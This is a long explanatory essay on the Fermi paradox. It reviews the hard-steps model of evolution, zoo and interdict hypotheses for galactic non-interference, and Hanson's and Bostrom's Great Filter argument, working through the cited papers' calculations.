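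The evidence that each step happened once comes from the tree of life. If eukaryotic cells had arisen twice and both lines had survived, there would be two separate groups of eukaryotes, but biologists have found only one. Eyes that form images have evolved perhaps 40 times, so nobody lists them as a separate hard step. Multicellularity has also evolved many times, so anyone who counts the animal version as a hard step has to argue that it is special.

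Hard steps should also be evenly spaced on average, since the random points divide the line into pieces of equal expected length. The gaps between the five candidates average 0.84 billion years and differ by a factor of two to three at most. Mills and colleagues grant that this makes the model more plausible, but the support is weak. The gaps between five randomly placed points typically differ from the average by about 85 per cent, whereas the actual gaps differ by 25 to 50 per cent, so the record is, if anything, more regular than chance would produce.

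Intelligence may also have been improbable because few planets start with the right conditions. Peter Ward and Donald Brownlee's *Rare Earth* (2000) argued that planets like ours are very scarce and that the accidents leading to animal life are also very unlikely. A planet's mass, composition and distance from its star are settled at the start and do not improve with time. If only one planet in a thousand starts out right, P falls by a factor of a thousand, but the time left on successful planets stays the same. Testing this half of the Rare Earth argument therefore requires surveys of other planets, since the Earth's timetable cannot show how scarce suitable planets are. Mills and colleagues consider it unclear how typical the Earth's starting conditions are.

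The biologist Ernst Mayr argued for rarity more simply, on the grounds that only one of some 50 billion species that have lived on Earth developed our kind of intelligence. Carl Sagan replied that many routes might lead to such intelligence, and that their combined chance could be high even if each is unlikely. His reply also challenges the hard-steps model, which counts a step only if intelligence could not evolve without it. If eukaryotic cells were just one of several possible routes, the relevant waiting time is the time until any of those routes is taken, which could be much shorter than the wait for eukaryotic cells alone.

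### Estimating the waiting times

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues chose four evolutionary steps and estimated how long each normally takes, whereas Carter had assumed that the steps were hard and counted them. The four were the origin of life, eukaryotic cells, sexual reproduction, and human language and intelligence. In one standard run, the Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago, life appeared by 3.8 billion years ago, eukaryotes by 1.8 billion and sex by 1.2 billion. Intelligence arrived at about the present, and the Earth stays habitable for another billion years.

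A Bayesian analysis also needs a prior, the weight given to each possible waiting time before considering the dates. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues gave equal weight to each tenfold range of waiting times, from the time a fast bacterium takes to double up to 10¹⁰ billion years. They then reweighted each combination of waiting times by how probable it makes the observed dates, given that all the steps had to finish while the Earth was habitable.

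Suppose, for simplicity, that intelligence required only one evolutionary step, which finished 4 billion years into a 5-billion-year window. Among planets where the step happens within the window, the probability density at that date is about 0.0007 per billion years if the mean wait is half a billion years, 0.14 if it is 5 billion, and 0.2 if it is 1,000 billion or longer. The dates of evolutionary steps can therefore rule out short mean waits but not long ones.

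The table shows the share of the total weight on waiting times that give an Earth-like planet more than the stated chance of reaching intelligence. Each cell lists the share before taking the dates into account, then the share after.

| Steps included | More than 1 in 100 | More than 1 in 10¹² | More than 1 in 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% → 2.6% | 66% → 25% | 94% → 68% |
| Life, eukaryotes, intelligence | 27% → 0.2% | 51% → 6% | 84% → 30% |
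| Life, eukaryotes, sex, intelligence | 18% → 0.03% | 39% → 1.4% | 71% → 11% |

One in 10²⁴ is roughly one success among all the stars in the observable universe. With four steps, 89 per cent of the probability weight falls below that, so we would probably be alone in the observable universe.

The result depends heavily on the prior as well as the dates. With four steps, the prior gives an 82 per cent probability that the chance of intelligence is below 1 in 100, even before the dates are considered. The longest waits it allows matter most, because the dates fit a wait of a trillion years and a wait of a billion trillion equally well. With three steps, the upper limit would have to fall from 10¹⁰ billion years to about 40 billion to give even a 10 per cent probability that the chance of intelligence is better than 1 in 10. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues regard such a limit as unreasonably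 strict. They point out that a protein with 300 units has more than 10²⁸⁵ possible shapes, and that before life began there was no natural selection to guide the search. That is a fair reason to allow enormous waits for the origin of life, but it is less convincing for the later steps, when selection was already at work.

They also tested the assumption that each step has the same chance of happening throughout the Earth's history. In one run, vertebrates could not live on land until oxygen had risen 800 million years ago, and intelligence could not evolve until vertebrates were living on land 340 million years ago. This made fast steps more plausible, but more than 60 per cent of the weight still fell on chances below 1 in 10¹².

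Whether we accept the "self-indication assumption" in philosophy makes a bigger difference. It holds that our existence favours theories on which there are more observers. If we adopt it, very long waits become very improbable and intelligence looks common. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues set it aside because it would also make us almost certain, without any astronomical evidence, that the universe is enormous or infinite. But they regard its plausibility as poorly understood, and their conclusion depends on rejecting it.

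### One origin or one survivor

In a February 2025 paper in *Science Advances*, Mills and colleagues challenge the idea that there were any hard steps, though they do not claim to have refuted the model. They propose instead that each of the five transitions was likely once conditions allowed it, but that those conditions took billions of years to develop. They therefore have to explain why each transition appears to have happened only once and why humans arrived so late.

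A transition may look unique because the other lineages that made it have died out. The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij found in 2006 that apparently unique innovations are concentrated in the distant past, before 540 million years ago, for which evidence is poorest. He also looked at more recent innovations that evolved repeatedly, such as a tooth that some sea snails use to attack prey. Between half and three quarters of the groups that evolved such an innovation and left a fossil record contain five species or fewer. Groups this small could easily vanish without a trace.

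Plants and algae can photosynthesise because an ancestor took in a cyanobacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a single event. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* did something very similar with a different cyanobacterium 90 to 140 million years ago. It has three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly not know that the event had happened twice.

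Alternatively, the first lineage to make a transition may have shut out later ones. It occupies the available habitats, and a poorly adapted newcomer cannot compete with an organism that has had millions of years to improve. It may also change the environment so that no other lineage can repeat the transition. For example, life probably began without free oxygen, and photosynthesis later ended those conditions by releasing it. Bacteria evolved ways to use light for energy at least twice, with different pigments, and one model suggests that the two kinds coexist because they exploit light differently. Each would still suppress any newcomer that resembled it.

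Mills and colleagues apply one or both explanations to every candidate. They cite an estimate that life could have started ten or more times, with only one line surviving. Early cyanobacteria may have suppressed rivals before the rivals' chemistry worked. Bacteria may have merged with other simple cells several times, producing something like a eukaryote each time. At least four lineages besides animals evolved complex bodies, though none has cells that can swallow other cells. Crows use tools, octopuses solve problems, and our species may have helped drive the Neanderthals to extinction.

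These arguments vary in strength. The Neanderthals were our close relatives, so their intelligence is weak evidence of how easily intelligence evolves from scratch. Octopuses use tools, but that is far short of the ability to build a radio telescope. The argument for lost eukaryotes is stronger because *Paulinella* shows that a comparable union of cells can happen again. But it shows only that earlier unions could have disappeared, and nobody has found one.

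### Waiting for the air to change

Carter rejected the first of his three possibilities because he could think of nothing that would delay intelligence for billions of years. Geologists can point to a lack of oxygen. The Earth's air held almost none until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and then probably between 1 and 10 per cent of today's level for well over a billion years. Oxygen settled near the modern level only about 400 million years ago. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen, and an open fire needs about 88 per cent. The Earth has thus been fit for humans for only the last 9 per cent of its history.

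If the window for creatures like us opened 400 million years ago and will close in a billion years, the time elapsed divided by the time left is 0.4. We would then be early in our window, and we would no longer need a hard step after the rise of oxygen to explain when we arrived.

Oxygen explains the earlier dates less well. Eukaryotic cells needed at most 0.4 per cent of today's oxygen level. The air had probably reached that level by 2.2 billion years ago, but the oldest clear eukaryotic fossils are about 1.65 billion years old. Geologists disagree about how much oxygen animals needed and when it was available. Oxygen cannot explain when life or photosynthesis began, since both came before the rise in oxygen. Mills and colleagues suggest that the early seas may have been too hot for cyanobacteria, which stop growing at about 70°C. Some chemical evidence from ancient rocks supports this,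 but many climate models put those seas below 40°C.

A more basic difficulty is explaining why, if the air had to change first, the change took about as long as the Sun's useful life, rather than a hundredth or a hundred times as long. Mills and colleagues allow that other planets may gain oxygen faster than the Earth did, more slowly or never. If most gain it faster, most observers should live on planets younger than ours, and we are unusual. If most gain it more slowly or never, the rise of oxygen is itself a hard step, and intelligence is rare. They concede this second point, and say that a version of the model with "geologic hard steps" would then still hold.

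They think it more likely that oxygen was bound to rise once photosynthesis had evolved. In some models, the ordinary cycling of chemicals between rocks, sea and air raises oxygen without a special trigger. A link between the star and the planet's atmosphere would remove the coincidence. The astrophysicist Mario Livio suggested one in 1999, arguing that complex life on land had to wait for an ozone layer and that the time the layer takes to form depends on the star.

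### Replies and the origin of life

Andrew Watson's *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (2025) combines the two accounts. In his version, a hard step is still a rare accident, but it sets off a planet-wide change that takes hundreds of millions of years, and the next step can't happen until that change is complete. With these delays included, Watson finds only two or three hard steps on the way to humans.

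In the simple formula, fixed delays reduce n, the number of improbable steps. If these delays take up 2 billion years of a 5.5-billion-year window, only 3.5 billion years remain for the improbable steps. With a billion years of the window left, n is then 2.5 instead of 4.5. Watson's version includes the best part of the geological argument, that evolution and the environment changed together, and still leaves intelligence improbable. But with fewer steps, each one must be much harder if they are to account for an empty galaxy.

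*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) also discusses the reassessment. The bottlenecks it proposes, the genetic code and symbolic language, are very close to the two steps Carter picked in 1983.

Other recent papers concern only the first step, the origin of life. The oldest fossils cited in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025) are 3.7 billion years old, so life began within about 700 million years of the first oceans. Evolution then took 3.7 billion years to produce us and has only about 0.9 billion left, so a start later than 2.8 billion years ago would have left too little time. We were therefore bound to observe a fairly early start, which makes it weaker evidence that life starts easily. The paper still argues for a rapid origin, and stresses the need to estimate the time life takes to begin together with the time intelligence takes to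 follow.

Whitmire makes a more radical objection in *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025). He says we should judge the probability of life as it stood before life began, when the Earth was an ordinary lifeless planet and no selection effect applied. Assuming fast and slow origins are equally plausible at the outset, he finds a probability above 0.91 that life normally starts quickly. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) uses this reasoning to set a lower limit on the number of civilisations. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) keeps to Carter's view that an early start may reflect only a selection effect.

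Carter's side has the stronger argument. The early Earth may have been typical of lifeless planets, but we are discussing Earth rather than one of the others because life succeeded here. In any case, an easy origin of life would remove only one step. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allowed life to start almost at once and considered only the origins of life and of eukaryotes, they assigned only a 16 per cent probability to the chance of completing both steps being better than 1 in 100.

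### Evidence that would settle it

A second, independent case of any of the five transitions would be the most powerful evidence, because it would rule out very long average waits, which the Earth's timetable cannot do. If a step takes 1,000 billion years on average, the chance that it happens again within 2 billion years is about 0.2 per cent. Life on Mars might not count as an independent case, because rocks travel between the planets and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues expect that any Martian life would share an ancestor with ours. Finding an easy way to produce life from chemicals in the laboratory would also be evidence against a hard first step.

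The atmospheres of other planets offer a test for hard steps that does not depend on Earth's history. According to Mills and colleagues, signs of life should be rare on Earth-like planets if the origin of life is hard. If the obstacle is photosynthesis or the rise of oxygen, many living worlds should have air like the early Earth's and few should have oxygen. If there are no hard steps, both kinds should be common, with oxygen on the older planets. Watson's model also predicts that astronomers may find worlds with air like the early Earth's.

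Astronomers would need to find about 100 planets with life but no oxygen to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of planets with life ever acquire it, but a few oxygen-rich worlds would be enough to show that photosynthesis is not extremely hard to evolve. Astronomers could also learn little about the later steps from an atmosphere, since microbes alone can fill the air with oxygen.

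Snyder-Beattie and colleagues offer a test based on red dwarfs, small stars that last about a trillion years. Because P grows with Tⁿ, a window 200 times longer than ours makes success 40,000 times more likely with two hard steps and 1.6 billion times more likely with four. If planets around red dwarfs were as habitable as the Earth, it would be surprising that we orbit a star like the Sun, so the model predicts that those planets are less habitable. However, most of that trillion years lies in the future, which weakens the test. No planet has yet had much more than twice the Earth's window, and doubling the window makes success only about 16 times more likely with four steps.

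On Earth, biologists could look for traces of extinct lineages that made the same transitions, and geologists could determine what conditions each transition needed and when they first existed. The case for chance would weaken if every transition followed soon after its conditions were met, and strengthen if one took another half a billion years with no environmental explanation.

If there are no hard steps, Mills and colleagues expect signs of technology to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. That would make the Fermi paradox harder to resolve, because biology would no longer explain the silence. The explanation would have to be something that happens to civilisations after they arise, or their decision to stay hidden.

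## 1987 to 2017: whether a rule of non-interference could hold across a galaxy

Ball proposed the zoo hypothesis without explaining how every civilisation within reach came to respect it, and Hart objected that a single exception would invalidate any such explanation. Over the next three decades, defenders of non-interference tried to explain where the rule came from and who upheld it. Some proposed an agreement among many civilisations, and others proposed a single power that controls our part of the Galaxy.

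### Expansion first, agreement afterwards

Martyn Fogg published the "interdict hypothesis" in *Icarus* in 1987. He accepted that civilisations have had ample time to fill the Galaxy, and supposed that the earliest ones did. In his account, they then adopted a common policy of protecting planets with life, because an undisturbed biosphere is worth more to them as a source of information than as another place to live. *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (Forgan, 2016) describes the interdict as a ban on civilisations contacting us or revealing themselves, for our sake and theirs. Fogg also described the idea in the magazine *Analog*, in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence and The Interdict Hypothesis* (1988).

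Fogg's sequence of events helps explain how a galaxy-wide rule of non-interference could hold. Civilisations that have run out of empty space have neighbours on every side, so they have a reason and an opportunity to negotiate. The policy can also be older than the life it protects, so nobody has to persuade settlers to leave a planet they already occupy.

His first stage is open to doubt, however. Turner (1985) argued in *Galactic Colonization and Competition in a Young Galactic Disk* that colonisers hinder one another. If so, there were always gaps between the settled regions, and a newcomer could develop in one without joining any agreement. The second stage needs every party to keep the agreement, which is less plausible the more parties there are.

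### The arithmetic of compliance

If each of N civilisations independently keeps the rule with probability p, the chance that all of them keep it is pᴺ. The table below uses p = 0.99 and shows how the odds improve if guards stop some of the violations. If guards stop nine out of ten, the chance that a given civilisation breaks the rule without being stopped falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000.

| Independent decision-makers | No guards | Guards stop 90% of violations | Guards stop 99% |
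|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.997 | 0.9997 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 0.00005 | 0.37 |

A breach of the rule becomes more likely over time, as it does with more civilisations. If five civilisations each have a 1 per cent chance of breaking the rule in any million years, the chance that none does so in 100 million years is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 per cent.

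The number of decision-makers is also easy to underestimate. In 2014 Jason Wright and colleagues used the term "monocultural fallacy" for the mistake of treating a spacefaring civilisation as though it had one culture and one set of aims. They found it in many replies to Hart that say civilisations refrain from expanding in order to live sustainably. The same criticism applies to the zoo hypothesis. Ten species with a hundred independent settlements each would make a thousand decision-makers, and any settlement may contain people who disagree with its government. *Aliens on Earth. Are reports of close encounters correct?* (2012) makes a similar point, that the keepers of a reserve need efficient control over their own trespassers and over accidental disclosures.

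The calculation fails, though, if the decisions have a common cause. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that something leads every civilisation to adopt and follow a rule of non-interference, and that otherwise they decide independently. The chance of universal compliance is then at least 10 per cent, even with a million civilisations. A defender of the zoo hypothesis therefore has to identify a cause that could reach every civilisation, rather than show that each would comply on its own.

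### A first civilisation with a long lead

One possible basis for a galaxy-wide rule is the example set by the first civilisation, an idea that goes back to the radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell. In *Temporal dispersion of the emergence of intelligence* (2011), Hair asked how long that civilisation would have had the Galaxy to itself. *New Models of Galactic Expansion* (Centauri Dreams, 2012) presents following this example as the one plausible way to make the zoo hypothesis work, since later civilisations might follow a particularly distinguished predecessor.

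Hair used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values to find the range of possible outcomes. He drew each civilisation's arrival date from a bell curve centred 13 billion years after the simulation's starting date. Different versions had 100, 1,000 or 10,000 civilisations and a standard deviation of 1.5, 1 or 0.65 billion years. He ran each version 100 times and measured the gap between the first and second arrivals.

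That gap was typically about 300 million years. It is long because the first civilisations arrive in the thin early tail of the curve, where arrival dates are far apart. With 10,000 civilisations and the widest spread, arrivals near the peak are about 380,000 years apart on average. When Forgan reran that version 10,000 times, the longest first gap was about 2 billion years.

A lead of 300 million years is long enough for the first civilisation to spread through the Galaxy, and it could use that time to set a rule for everyone else. But Hair's simulation does not model behaviour, so it cannot show that the first civilisation would do this or that later ones would follow the rule. It also assumes the number of civilisations and a bell curve of arrival times. If arrivals were still becoming more frequent today, the gap between the first two could be longer or shorter than he found.

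### How light speed limits agreement

A civilisation can't follow a rule it hasn't heard of, and no message travels faster than light. A proposal sent across 50,000 light years would take 100,000 years to get an answer. The speed of light also limits enforcement, because no warning can overtake a radio message that a dissenter has already sent to us. To stop the message, guards must already be at its source or in its path.

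Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, added distance to Hair's simulation. He scattered the civilisations at random over a ring between 7 and 9 kiloparsecs from the Galaxy's centre, which is about 59,000 light years across. For each civilisation and the next to arise, he calculated

H = c²(Δt)² − d²

where Δt is the time between the two arrivals, d the distance between them and c the speed of light. If H is positive, a signal from the first can arrive before the second has built a radio telescope. Take two civilisations 30,000 light years apart. If the second arises 50,000 years after the first, signals have been reaching its planet for up to 20,000 years by the time it can hear them. If it arises after only 10,000 years, it has 20,000 years to develop its own customs before it hears anything.

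Forgan described civilisations that each pass their culture to the next as a "chain of culture", which breaks wherever H is negative. In all five of Hair's versions, H swung between positive and negative and averaged about zero, so the chain broke repeatedly. Forgan also ran a more realistic simulation, using the known history of star formation and two populations of civilisations, one sparse and one crowded. The chain broke in all 30 runs with the sparse population. With the crowded population, H was hardly ever much above zero. He concluded that several partial hegemonies were more likely than a total one.

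One of Forgan's figures suggests that his signals were too slow. He says that an H of 2,000 square kiloparsecs gives a civilisation about 50 million years to broadcast to the next one. The square root of H is about 45 kiloparsecs, which light crosses in about 146,000 years. A signal would take 50 million years only if it travelled at less than 1/300 of the speed of light. If he used the same speed throughout, his chains broke far too easily.

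The simple version is easy to check using the real speed of light. Two random points on the ring are about 33,000 light years apart on average, so a link breaks when two successive civilisations arise within roughly 33,000 years of each other. With 100 civilisations whose arrival times have a spread of 1.5 billion years, the chance that at least one link breaks is about 6 per cent. With 1,000 civilisations, about six links break, and with 10,000, about 600. Forgan's conclusion therefore holds for a crowded galaxy but probably not for a nearly empty one.

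A broken link may not matter much, because Forgan accepted that a civilisation that lasts long enough can repair the chain by reaching later arrivals itself. If the first civilisation has a lead of 300 million years, its signals crossed the ring long ago, and light speed no longer prevents it from influencing anyone. It only needs to have survived, or to have left something behind to communicate on its behalf. Forgan thought this unlikely, and called the zoo hypothesis a "soft" solution because it needs such special conditions.

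### One club or several cliques

In his 2016 paper, Forgan gave civilisations a limited lifetime and counted the groups that formed. He placed them in a thicker ring, 6 to 10 kiloparsecs from the centre, and sorted them by arrival date. The first led a group. Every later civilisation joined if the leader's signals could reach it before it arose and while both were alive. The first one left out started a second group, and so on until every civilisation belonged to one. He ran each combination of settings 30 times.

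With lifetimes of 100,000 years, the result depended on how closely the arrivals were bunched. When arrival dates had a standard deviation of 100 million years, every civilisation was its own group until there were more than 300 civilisations. With a standard deviation of 1 million years and more than 1,000 civilisations, the number of groups fell to about three. The groups overlapped in space, and some stretched across the whole ring.

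This is the opposite of Hair's result, in which a wide spread of dates helps because it gives the first civilisation a longer lead. *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (2015) had already called the earlier simulations inconsistent. The disagreement comes mostly from different assumptions about survival. In Hair's scenario the first civilisation's influence lasts, whereas Forgan's leading civilisations die after 100,000 years and so can influence only those that arrive soon after them.

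Longer lifetimes should produce a single "Galactic Club", but Forgan gives three different figures for the lifetime required: about 250,000 years for 500 civilisations in his results, above 1 million years in his conclusions, and several million in his abstract. The abstract's figure fits his method best. Even when the 500 civilisations arise closest together, the first and last appear about 6 million years apart, and the first must still exist for the last to join it. By the same reasoning, if each group's leader lasts 100,000 years, there should have been dozens of groups rather than three.

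The method also has two opposing biases. It produces too many groups because a civilisation can join one only through its leader, so traditions passed on by the leader's followers don't count. It also assumes that every civilisation that hears from a leader in time adopts the leader's culture and never rebels, which makes the groups too few. Forgan adds that groups may merge or reach a political settlement after they meet, or may drop a rule as new members bring in other ideas.

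A zoo would still be possible with several groups. Its likelihood depends on the number of separate decisions and how likely each is to favour leaving us alone. If three groups each have a 99 per cent chance of adopting the rule, it holds with probability 0.97. If each is as likely to reject it as adopt it, the probability is 0.125. Forgan suspected that any uniform rule would have to be imposed, perhaps against the wishes of many civilisations, and that a neighbouring clique might ignore the "local signage" around the Earth.

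### One power in charge of our region

Hart's objection is much weaker if only one power can reach us. Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, worked out when that would be true. His probes travel at one per cent of light speed in hops of up to 100 light years, and each spends 1,000 years building a factory and sending out new probes. A full hop takes 10,000 years, so the frontier advances 100 light years every 11,000 years, and the probes explore the Galaxy in about 10 million years.

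Barlow then considered two unknowns that together determine what kind of galaxy we live in. T is the average number of years between new civilisations, and L is the number of years each civilisation or its probes remain active.

| Condition | What the Galaxy is like |
|---|---|
| T above 10¹⁰ | We are probably the only civilisation it has ever had |
| L below T, T up to 10¹⁰ | Others have existed, but only their ruins remain |
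| L at least T, T at least 10⁷ | One civilisation explores everything before the next arises, and can control all later ones |
| L³ above 10¹⁴ × T, T up to 10⁷ | The zones of several civilisations cover the Galaxy |
| L³ between 10¹⁰ × T and 10¹⁴ × T | Probes seldom reach us, but two-way radio contact is possible |
| L³ below 10¹⁰ × T, L at least T | We can receive signals only from civilisations that have since died |

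The zoo hypothesis belongs in the third and fourth rows. In the third, a single power has no rivals to persuade. In the fourth, there are several powers, and Barlow considered three ways they might deal with one another. If their probes mingled freely, there should be many in the Solar System, and we have seen none. If they fought, they would have used up every available asteroid and gas cloud for weapons, yet the Solar System is intact and stars are still forming. The remaining possibility is that they agreed on borders, in which case the Earth lies inside one power's zone and only that power's policy matters.

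Barlow thought such borders were enforceable because an arriving probe must use a great deal of energy over a long period to brake. His probes weigh about 10 million tonnes with fuel. Bringing one to a stop from one per cent of light speed within a century takes about 14 trillion watts, somewhat less than humanity uses now. The owners of the system would see the probe coming, and it would arrive short of fuel and easy to quarantine.

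Radio signals could cross a border that stops probes. If a new civilisation arises every 1,000 years, zones cover the Galaxy once civilisations last longer than about 460,000 years, at which point about 460 of them exist at once. Any of them could send us a signal. If each has a 99 per cent chance of staying quiet, the chance that all do is about 1 per cent. The owner of our zone could jam or absorb the signals before they reached us, but that is a much larger task than guarding a planet. Unless one power controls the whole Galaxy, Barlow's proposal therefore explains the absence of settlers on Earth better than the absence of signals.

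The physicist Beatriz Gato-Rivera had suggested something similar in *The Fermi Paradox in the light of the Inflationary and Brane World Cosmologies* (2004). She supposes that advanced civilisations have already colonised all or large parts of typical galaxies, and that a few primitive "subcivilisations" like ours live inside their territory without knowing it. She does not assume that advanced civilisations share an ethical code. Some are aggressive and some are not, and she thinks the fact that we have never been attacked may be a clue that the local one is not aggressive. But we would also not have been attacked if no other civilisations existed, so this does little to favour her explanation over rarity.

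Gato-Rivera also used the idea to answer a puzzle from the physicist Ken Olum. In 2003 Olum calculated that if large civilisations exist, all but about one individual in 100 million should belong to one, and asked why we do not. She replied that we may belong to one without being citizens, and that we are not typical observers. Her reply is consistent with what we see, but our position remains improbable, because we would still have to be among the very few who don't know they live within a large civilisation.

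To explain the lack of signals, Gato-Rivera adds her Undetectability Conjecture, in which civilisations camouflage themselves for fear of aggressive ones. Self-preservation is a more plausible shared motive than kindness, because a civilisation benefits from its own camouflage whatever others do. But the conjecture again depends on nearly every civilisation following the same rule. She also allows that the camouflage could deceive our telescopes and space probes even within the Solar System, in which case no observation we can now make would count against the conjecture.

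### How long the rule must last

A single power avoids the problem of many civilisations having to agree, but it must keep to the same rule for a very long time. Life has existed on Earth for about 4 billion years. If the reserve is that old and the rule has a constant chance of lapsing, such a rule must last 5.8 billion years on average to have a 50% chance of surviving until now. With an average of 100 million years, the chance is e⁻⁴⁰, or about 4 in 10¹⁸.

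A lapse might do no harm if nobody wanted the Earth at the time, and a new regime might restore the reserve. The reserve could also be young. If a power took over our region 10 million years ago, its rule would need to last only about 14 million years on average to have an even chance of surviving until now. But then something else has to explain why nobody settled here during the preceding 4 billion years, which again raises Hart's question about coincidences of timing.

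Over such periods the power itself would change. At the pace of Barlow's frontier, its distant settlements would have been apart for millions of years, and an order from the centre could take tens of thousands of years to reach them. It would soon stop acting as a single power, so assuming that it would keep one policy repeats the monocultural fallacy. A small zone would be easier to hold together, but it would have more neighbours able to send signals in.

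Machines might keep a rule more faithfully than living rulers. Barlow's probes would not, because he designed them to depend on their makers. Every 100 years the nearest colonies send the home planet the question "Shall we continue?", and after 1,000 years without a positive answer they order the others to stop building probes. Machines that enforced the rule after their makers were gone would have to continue until told to stop. Sagan and Newman feared this kind of machine, and a civilisation cautious enough to set up a reserve might be too cautious to build it.

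### Reasons to leave us alone

Most defenders of the zoo hypothesis suppose that contact would harm us. Gato-Rivera (2005), in *A Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, expects that open contact would destroy our civilisation. In her view, people who learned that the aliens lived for 1,000 years would demand the same. She also thinks we need to believe in our own ability to make progress, and that beings as far beyond us as we are beyond gorillas would leave us feeling "worthless and stupid, especially scientists".

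This is a reason for secrecy as well as restraint, and the zoo hypothesis needs both. A civilisation that only wanted to leave the Earth unsettled could do so while remaining visible from a distance. It would have a reason to hide only if it believed that even knowledge of its existence would do harm. In some versions the secrecy is temporary, and contact follows once we reach a technological, intellectual or social milestone. That gives the civilisation a reason to watch us, but nobody knows what the milestone is, so our failure to reach it can explain any length of silence.

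Fogg suggests that the keepers would leave life undisturbed out of self-interest, because it is a valuable source of information. *A biotic cosmos demystified?* (2011) objects that ancient and sophisticated civilisations "would be unlikely to learn anything from us". That seems too strong, since a biologist can learn by studying bacteria. A better objection is that information has diminishing returns. The first few living planets may be extremely valuable, but a civilisation already studying 10,000 has less reason to leave the next one untouched, and Earth would have to be one of those it did.

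Advanced species may also have ethical reasons not to leave us alone. Tough, in *What Role Will Extraterrestrials Play In Humanity's Future?*, expects them to observe us unobtrusively but also to want to help a good deal, perhaps by intervening immediately to prevent a nuclear holocaust, working over the long term to reduce grave dangers, and improving less dangerous areas of life. Even Gato-Rivera's hosts are not strict about non-interference, since she supposes that they may have helped us discreetly throughout history and protected us from large meteorites and nuclear accidents.

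This disagreement makes it less likely that good intentions alone would lead all advanced civilisations to the same rule. Two civilisations could care equally about our welfare and still differ over whether to stop a plague, since one might give more weight to saving lives and the other to our independence. If even one civilisation that favoured saving lives intervened openly, we would know it existed.

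## 1998 to 2022: the Great Filter and what silence implies for our own survival

If nearly every path from lifeless matter to an expanding civilisation fails at some step, our own prospects depend on whether we have already passed that step. In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) drew this conclusion from the arguments of Hart and Tipler. He thought earlier writers on the silence had paid too little attention to what it implies for choices we face now.

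### Nine steps and an empty universe

Hanson listed nine steps on the way to a civilisation that visibly colonises much of the universe, and noted that the list was incomplete:

1. A suitable star system, including organic chemicals
2. Something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. Simple single-celled life
4. Complex single-celled life
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Multicellular life
7. Tool-using animals with big brains
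8. Our present stage
9. An explosion of colonisation

The ninth step, an expansion that would fill the Galaxy and then others at close to the speed of light, did not look especially hard to Hanson, since life on Earth spreads into every niche it can reach. He gave our descendants a better than one in a thousand chance of starting it within a million years.

Yet none of the billion trillion stars in our past universe has produced such an expansion. Let p be the chance that a star's planets produce a civilisation like ours, and q the chance that such a civilisation goes on to expand. The expected number of expansions is then roughly 10²¹ × p × q. Since we see none, this number is probably not much greater than one, so p × q is probably no more than about 10⁻²¹. An early filter, which lies behind us, makes p tiny, while a late filter, which lies ahead of us, makes q tiny.

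This is why our own future looks bleak if civilisations like ours evolve easily. If one star in a million produces such a civilisation, q can't be much more than 10⁻¹⁵. If nobody can travel between galaxies, only the 10¹¹ stars of our own Galaxy count and q could be as high as 10⁻⁵, which is still very low.

Hanson thought that most of the filter was biological. He guessed that evolution had passed about nine hard steps, and added two that succeed or fail only once: getting the right planet and surviving our present stage. If each of the eleven cuts the number of candidates by a factor of 100 on average, together they cut it by a factor of 10²², which is enough to explain the silence. A hard step would then take about 30 billion years on average, and we would have about a one per cent chance of neither destroying ourselves nor permanently banning colonisation. But the equal split was only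 an illustration. If the other ten steps each cut the number by a factor of 160 instead of 100, they account for the whole filter, and the silence no longer implies that our own chances are poor.

On these figures, social explanations have to account for a very high failure rate. Hanson thought it possible, though unlikely, that only one world in a million at our stage avoids nuclear war or ecological collapse. Even that would account for only six of the 21 factors of ten.

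Hanson also doubted that a reserve around the Earth could explain the silence, because the rest of the sky looks natural too. Expanding civilisations might leave some places untouched, but we should then see altered stars beyond the boundary. Our Galaxy does not look like a preserve among rebuilt ones either, since its neighbours look much the same. The reserve would have to include nearly all visible matter, an arrangement he called a "common zoo". A dissenter could break its silence with little effort, since the energy of a single star might power an intermittent signal detectable across the universe. This is Hart's objection on a cosmic scale, but it assumes that advanced civilisations visibly rebuild what they occupy. It does not apply to a zoo whose keepers live quietly or whose engineering leaves starlight unchanged.

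### Why life on Mars would be bad news

A decade later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this reasoning to the search for life on Mars in *Where Are They?* (2008). He hoped the probes would find nothing. If life had begun independently on two planets in one solar system, its origin could not be very improbable, and the filter would have to come later. More complex Martian life would be worse news, because it would rule out more of the early steps as candidates for the filter.

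Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the main filter is the origin of life, a 35 per cent chance that it lies between the origin of life and vertebrates, a 5 per cent chance that it lies between vertebrates and technology, and a 20 per cent chance that it lies ahead of us. Finding microbes that arose independently on Mars would eliminate the first possibility and raise the last to 33 per cent. Finding the fossil of an independently evolved vertebrate would raise it to 80 per cent. Bostrom thought such a fossil would be the worst news ever printed on a newspaper cover.

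Hanson had already noted that even a separate origin would not be enough if the two planets had shared some condition that is rare elsewhere. The argument also assumes that a filter exists. Bostrom admitted that he could not rule out the zoo hypothesis, but he set it aside as less plausible.

Finding no life on Mars would be weaker evidence than finding some. Even if life starts easily, Mars might have had just a 50 per cent chance of producing it, in which case finding none would only double the odds that the origin of life is hard. Bostrom also warned that the filter could lie in both our past and our future, so even a very improbable past would not guarantee our survival.

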